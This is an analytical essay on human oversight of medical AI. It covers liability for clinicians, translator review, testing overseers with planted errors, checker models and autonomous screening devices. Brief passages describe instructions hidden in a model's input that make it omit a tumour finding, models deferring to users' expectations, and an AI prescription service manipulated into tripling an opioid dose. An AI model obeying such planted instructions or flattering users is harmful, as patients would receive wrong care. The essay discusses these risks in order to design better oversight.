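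The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the government has committed to the public search tool and to keeping patients informed about AI use, and that the health department will work with the Patient Safety Commissioner on redress. The changes will take time, because acceptance did not change the law and a full timetable is due only by spring 2027, as Burges Salmon note. The regulator can test some ideas sooner. The third phase of its AI Airlock programme will focus on monitoring after sale, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

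### Whether the reporting clinician will be blamed

Better forms will not help much if clinicians fear being blamed for what they report. A doctor who caught the methotrexate error can report it safely, because the report shows careful work. But a doctor who signed the letter and learned of the mistake when the patient became ill would have to put on record that they approved a dangerous dose. Fear of blame therefore discourages the reports that manufacturers most need, about errors that the overseer did not stop.

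In a 2026 paper, Medical Protection, a British organisation that supports doctors and dentists in legal disputes, described the legal risks clinicians face when using AI. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) recounts that a clinician who rejects an appropriate AI recommendation may be accused of negligence if the patient does badly. A clinician who follows a bad recommendation may become the "liability sink", the obvious person to sue, despite having little control over the system and perhaps little understanding of how it reached its conclusion.

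Medical Protection wants the law changed and points to a gap in product liability. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a person injured by a defective product can claim from its producer without proving negligence. But courts have held that software is not a "product" under the Act. The Act can apply to AI that is part of a physical product, but a patient harmed by standalone software has to rely mainly on negligence. The clinician is often the easiest party to claim against, particularly when the software company is abroad or insolvent.

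Others think that negligence law can already deal with these cases without making the doctor liable for everyone else's mistakes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts who issue statements on how English law applies to new technology, emphasises that negligence law is flexible. A court can ask who owed the patient a duty of care, what standard each party had to meet, whether a failure caused the harm, and whether the harm was too remote. Phillips adds that a court could divide the blame between a hospital that bought the tool without assessing it and a manufacturer that made inaccurate claims about it.

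1COR QMLR's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) argues that a legal requirement for human supervision suggests that supervisors should be liable when they supervise negligently. This is reasonable for a doctor who signs letters without opening them. But a doctor who misses a stroke that the software has erased from the scan has not been negligent in any ordinary sense, because careful reading would not have revealed the stroke.

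Between these extremes, a court has to decide what a reasonable doctor would have noticed, with very little case law on medical AI to guide it. Phillips accepts that this leaves doctors, hospitals and manufacturers unable to predict the standard they will have to meet. Guidance from professional bodies may influence the courts, and measured detection rates could also help. If at least 65% of doctors miss a certain error in tests, it is harder to call one of them unusually careless, though an English court can still find that a common practice was unreasonable.

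Respondents to the call for evidence disagreed about whether the present law is sufficient. Among industry respondents, 14% considered it sufficient and 62% thought it worked in most cases but left some gaps. Half of the health professionals and 75% of patients and members of the public called it insufficient. A doctor's willingness to report depends on what the doctor expects to happen, so these opinions matter even though they are not evidence of how courts would decide.

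The case for negligence law is least convincing here. A court may eventually divide the blame fairly, but the doctor has to decide whether to report within days of the incident, and a judgment may be years away. National Health Service (NHS) indemnity schemes usually pay the damages for NHS work, and NHS Resolution, which runs the schemes in England, published guidance in September 2026 on how they apply when AI is involved. Indemnity removes much of the financial fear, but it does not protect a doctor from a complaint to their professional regulator or from the embarrassment of having signed the letter.

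The Commission acknowledged liability sinks but, as Mills & Reeve note, referred to work elsewhere instead of making specific recommendations on liability. Hospitals can act without waiting for that work. They could promise not to discipline staff who promptly report honest mistakes, unless they were reckless. They could also have the product send its original draft with each report, so that investigators start with both what the software wrote and the doctor's signature.

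## Proposals to appoint, test and assist the person who checks

Incident reports cover only faults that somebody noticed. To catch more faults, a hospital could appoint an overseer better placed to judge the output, measure how many errors its overseers find, or give them automated help. Each proposal meets some of the four conditions for oversight but not others. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that also lists time to assess the outputs as a requirement.

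### A qualified translator for machine translation

Suppose an American hospital uses a language model to translate discharge instructions from English into Armenian. The doctor can't read Armenian and the patient can't read English. If the model translates "once a week" as "once a day", neither can find the error by comparing the two texts.

American civil-rights law brings in someone who can read both. The regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

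- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language

This rule is in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down only the parts of the same regulation that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The other provisions still apply, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy organisation, says the law binds almost every organisation in the health care system and prohibits unintentional as well as intentional discrimination.

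The health department had reasons for caution. *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, an article on the translation industry news site Slator, reports that when the department explained an earlier version of the rule, it conceded that automated translation of medical documents can cause very serious misunderstandings and may be highly unreliable for certain languages. The article also cites a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency care as evidence that such systems were unfit for some medical uses. Today's language models may well do better, particularly in widely spoken languages, but in less common ones a hospital will probably find more errors and fewer translators to catch them.

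The translator has independent evidence, because the English original does not come from the translation software. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's summary, the department also does not let a hospital simply rely on an employee who claims to be fluent. But the rule doesn't specify what share of errors a translator must catch, and a translator who reviews fluent machine text all day may start to skim it. A translator also checks only whether the two texts match, so if the English instructions contain the wrong dose, an accurate translation will repeat it.

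The review may also come too late. According to McDermott Will & Emery, the translator must review critical documents "as soon as practicable". A patient who goes home on Saturday with the wrong methotrexate instructions could take two daily doses before a translator reviews the instructions on Monday. The regulation also requires language services to be accurate and timely, which supports a stricter reading. It does not require anyone to report the error to the software's developer, so other hospitals may get the same error.

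Spoken translation is harder to fit into this arrangement. Mondaq notes that the legal framework does not clearly include or exclude AI translation, but reads the review requirement as covering interpreting too. A qualified interpreter would have to listen to an entire live consultation to catch errors, and could do the interpreting instead.

Other devices could have a similar reviewer if the source material exists and somebody can read it. For example, a hospital could appoint someone to compare a scribe's notes with the recordings, but it could not do this for a reconstructed brain scan, because no readable original exists. The main obstacle to reviewing chatbot conversations is cost, as the live supervision of AMIE showed.

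### Testing overseers in routine work

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards under which physicians should be responsible for any harm from their use of AI, even though they may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. A hospital that holds its doctors to this standard should know how many AI errors they can catch.

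A hospital can measure how the software's advice affects a doctor's accuracy by recording each decision twice. The doctor enters a provisional diagnosis, the software locks it and shows its advice, and the doctor then enters a final diagnosis. Suppose that in 200 cases the doctor was right 150 times before the advice and 160 times after it. The advice might have corrected 10 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 30 and caused 20. The totals are the same either way, so the hospital can tell which happened only by comparing both diagnoses in each case with the correct one, once it is known.

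Recording a first opinion also gives the doctor something to compare the advice with. But it takes time, and a doctor in a hurry may type anything to unlock the advice. Before opening a drafted note, the doctor could list the main symptoms, medicines and follow-up plans. A listed symptom missing from the draft would then be easy to spot.

Planted errors measure detection more directly, because the hospital knows in advance which outputs are wrong. The number it needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect. Suppose it wants to tell an overseer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 80%, and sets the pass mark at 75%. The binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in repeated independent trials, produces these results:

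| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that the 60% overseer passes | Chance that the 80% overseer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 80% |
| 40 | 30 | 4% | 84% |
| 80 | 60 | under 1% | 89% |

About 40 planted errors are therefore enough for a reasonably reliable test of one person. To show that a training course has raised a group's detection rate from 60% to 80%, the hospital would need about 80 planted errors before the course and 80 after it, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

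If a doctor signs 40 drafts a day and one in 100 contains a planted error, testing that doctor 40 times takes 100 working days. Planting an error in one draft in 20 would shorten this to 20 days, but the doctor might become more alert than usual because errors are more common. A department of 20 doctors could instead give each of them two planted errors. The department would then have a rough figure for its doctors as a group but learn almost nothing about any one of them.

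The hospital must also count false alarms, or someone could pass by rejecting everything.

A planted error can harm a patient if the overseer misses it and the hospital fails to remove it. For example, if a hospital group tests 500 doctors with 40 errors each and they catch 60%, the software has to remove the 8,000 they miss. If removal fails once in 1,000 times, eight planted errors reach patients. A doctor could also act on a false result before signing anything, perhaps by telephoning the patient.

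The safest way to test doctors is to insert fictional patients or copies of old cases into the queue, so that no current patient depends on the answer. This suits radiologists, who often read scans of people they have never met, better than family doctors, who may notice that they don't know the patient. If a test has to use a real patient's draft, the software should hold the draft until it has revealed the error and the doctor has signed a corrected version. Hospitals should not plant errors in emergencies. They should tell staff that tests take place, but not when.

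Regulators could ask manufacturers to run such tests before sale, when no patient is at risk. TU Dresden (2026) reports that researchers in Dresden, Oxford and Geneva have written a practical guide to evaluating risks from the way people use AI devices. They plan to develop it further on real products.

### A second model as a check

A hospital could have a second model check each output and flag those that look wrong. This looks very effective if the two models make unrelated mistakes. If each is wrong in 10% of cases, the first model would be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the second would also be wrong in only ten of those.

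But models trained on similar texts are likely to err on the same cases. If *a* and *b* are the two error rates and *r* is the correlation between the models' errors, the probability that both are wrong is *ab* + *r*√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)]. With both rates at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, so a correlation of 0.44 raises the probability from 1% to about 5%.

The table shows how this affects a checker that flags every disagreement between the models. The table assumes that when both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

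| Per 1,000 cases | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Faulty outputs not flagged | 10 | 50 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |

In each column, half of the flags are right, so a doctor who judged the checker by its flags would not discover that it missed five times as many errors in the second column. Someone has to examine the outputs it did not flag to find that out.

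A missing flag can also make the doctor less careful. Suppose a doctor working without the checker catches 60 of the 100 faulty outputs. With the checker in the second column, the doctor catches 45 of the 50 that it flags, and needs to catch at least 15 of the other 50 (30%) to do as well as before. If the doctor catches fewer because those outputs weren't flagged, the checker makes oversight worse. This is plausible, because radiologists have spent less time on images in which AI found nothing.

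Medical evidence for using a second model to check the first is encouraging but limited. In the 2026 nudge trial, ratings from three other models may have helped physicians, but only with planted errors, and there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make the same ones.

EKFZ for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine*, a research centre's summary of a 2026 review in *Nature* by Clusmann and co-authors, describes some ways a model and its checker could make the same error. Someone can hide an instruction in the material a model reads, and the model may then fail to report a tumour visible in a tissue sample. Two models that read the same material could both follow the instruction. According to the review, models can also adapt too strongly to what the user seems to expect. A checker that sees the first model's confident answer might defer to it, so it would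 be better for the checker to assess the case before seeing that answer.

A simple rule with its own source of data may add more to the check than another large model would. Software that compares the dose in a letter with the dose in the pharmacy's records can catch a mistaken "once a day" without interpreting the rest of the letter, so persuasive wording won't affect the result. It will miss the error if the pharmacy's record is wrong too.

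### Sending only some outputs to a reviewer

If nobody has time to check every output properly, a hospital can have its reviewers check only the riskiest ones. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes a system that does this for medication instructions. A language model rewrites the instructions for patients with cognitive disabilities or poor sight. Software then checks how readable the new text is, how closely its meaning matches the original and whether its facts are consistent with the source.

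The system holds an output for a human reviewer if a score falls below a threshold, the text contains safety-critical content, or uncertainty is high. It also holds outputs that contradict the patient's structured medication data or omit a warning about a known danger. The reviewer can approve the text, reject it or ask for changes. Other supervisors look for patterns across many outputs, such as a rising number of mismatched doses.

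This design does more than the other proposals to get faults fixed. The system records each reviewer's reasons and links them to the requirement that the text failed, so developers can change a rule, a prompt or a threshold. Developers learn much less when a doctor corrects a draft without comment.

But if the model wrongly writes "once a day" with high confidence, the uncertainty signal may miss the error. Another trigger could still catch it, since a dose is safety-critical and the wrong one would contradict a correct medication list. But nearly every medication instruction contains a dose, so a hospital would have to go back to checking almost everything, or send only the doubtful instructions to a reviewer and depend on the software to detect its own errors.

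The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the system sends for review, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty. The system sends 200 for review, including 35 of the faulty ones, and an unhurried reviewer catches 80% of those 35. That stops 28 faulty outputs, or 56% of the total. A hurried reviewer who checked all 1,000 and caught 60% of the faulty ones would stop 30. Selective review would do almost as well with a fifth of the reading, and the reviewer might stay more alert because more than one in six of the outputs sent for review would be faulty. However, if the system sent only 20 of the faulty outputs, the unhurried reviewer would stop only 16.

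Supervisors can't detect this problem from the number of outputs the system sends for review, because that number falls both when the model makes fewer errors and when it makes the same errors more confidently. Hospitals should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the outputs that the system would release without review. In the example, 15 of those 800 outputs are faulty, so a sample of 100 would contain about two faulty outputs. A useful estimate of the error rate would require a sample of several hundred.

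Jerry and colleagues did not test their system with users. They treat the automatic scores as risk detectors and acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how well the scores match human judgement. Their design is a plausible way to organise reviewers, but nobody yet knows how many dangerous instructions it would stop.

### Support beyond the bedside

The *Nature* review supports human oversight but opposes leaving it to individual clinicians. It recommends local teams to oversee AI in each institution, and central units to detect incidents across institutions and coordinate the response. The reason it gives is that risks arise throughout a system's life, from the training data to the way clinicians use it. A team that compares thousands of answers has a better chance of detecting tampered training data than a clinician, who cannot detect it from a single answer.

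Local teams would also give clinicians somewhere to report doubtful outputs and could run tests with planted errors, but they would not give clinicians more time. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* viewpoint which argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval. A hospital that creates an oversight team but still expects a doctor to approve a draft every 20 seconds would still have that problem.

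Europe's science and medical academies also want strict human supervision of high-risk health AI. But the radiologist who led their working group accepts that overly rigid rules hold back tools of real clinical value, according to Infobae's *Expertos europeos reclaman una "supervisión humana estricta" para la IA sanitaria* (2026). The academies propose regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test new tools for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox would be a good place to measure how well overseers perform.

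### Devices that work without an overseer

Others would rather have proof that some devices are safe without an overseer. The best precedent is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟*, an article from the Arabic news site Khaberni, reports that in a prospective trial an autonomous system detected 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). Such systems can work in primary care with no retina specialist on site.

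Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to screen 1,000 people with diabetes for eye disease, and 100 of them have it. The system finds 87 of the 100, misses 13, and also flags 84 healthy people. A specialist who examines everyone flagged will correct the false alarms, but nobody checks the 829 people whom the system clears. The clinic doesn't expect a nurse with no training in reading retinas to catch the 13 missed cases. It accepts the lack of a check because the trial measured the error rate in advance, and because many of these patients might otherwise not have had their eyes examined.

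An overseer can also make a good device's results worse. The user in the first section noticed 60% of faulty outputs and rejected 4% of correct ones. Suppose this user corrects every fault they notice, but replaces half of the correct outputs they reject with something worse. If the device's error rate is *p*, the user corrects 0.6*p* of all outputs and spoils 0.02(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is about 3%. If the device is wrong less often than that, and each mistake does the same harm, patients would be better off without this overseer.

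Some evidence supports this. GPT-4 alone outperformed physicians who had access to it in two of the studies described earlier, although BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cautions that such studies don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece by a physician, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did seven percentage points better with AI than without it, but fewer than half of the human–AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. The same article describes a 2026 trial in Kenya in which AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failures, so a more accurate system does not necessarily make patients healthier.

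Access to care is the other argument. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), an emergency physician who has joined a medical AI company writes that many Americans are choosing between AI and nothing. A rule that a doctor must review every answer may leave someone who cannot get an appointment with no answer at all. But the physician also reports that researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose. An ordinary accuracy trial would not reveal this weakness, because its patients aren't trying to mislead the system.

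An eye-screening system is much easier to validate than a general medical chatbot. It answers one question about one kind of image, and specialists can establish the right answer, whereas a chatbot can receive any question and make a mistake in any sentence. If a developer finds no serious errors in *n* representative tests, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of serious errors is about 3/*n*. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than one answer in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 tests with no serious errors, and would have to repeat them after any update that might change the answers. That is feasible for a narrow task such as renewing one kind of prescription, but nobody can say what a representative set of tests would contain for a product that answers any medical question.

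A device could gain independence from supervision in stages. The American Medical Association published a framework in October 2026 under which AI that performs clinical functions gains authority only through evidence and keeps it only through demonstrated performance. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) describes the framework as non-binding. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports a similar proposal by a senior Google regulatory executive and a Harvard health policy scholar. Their proposal includes supervised practice and, like the competency assessment FDA is considering, is modelled on how medicine trains clinicians.

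Supervised practice provides good evidence only if the supervisor is paying attention. Before letting the device work alone, a hospital should test the supervisor with planted errors and have independent clinicians check a sample of the outputs the supervisor approved.
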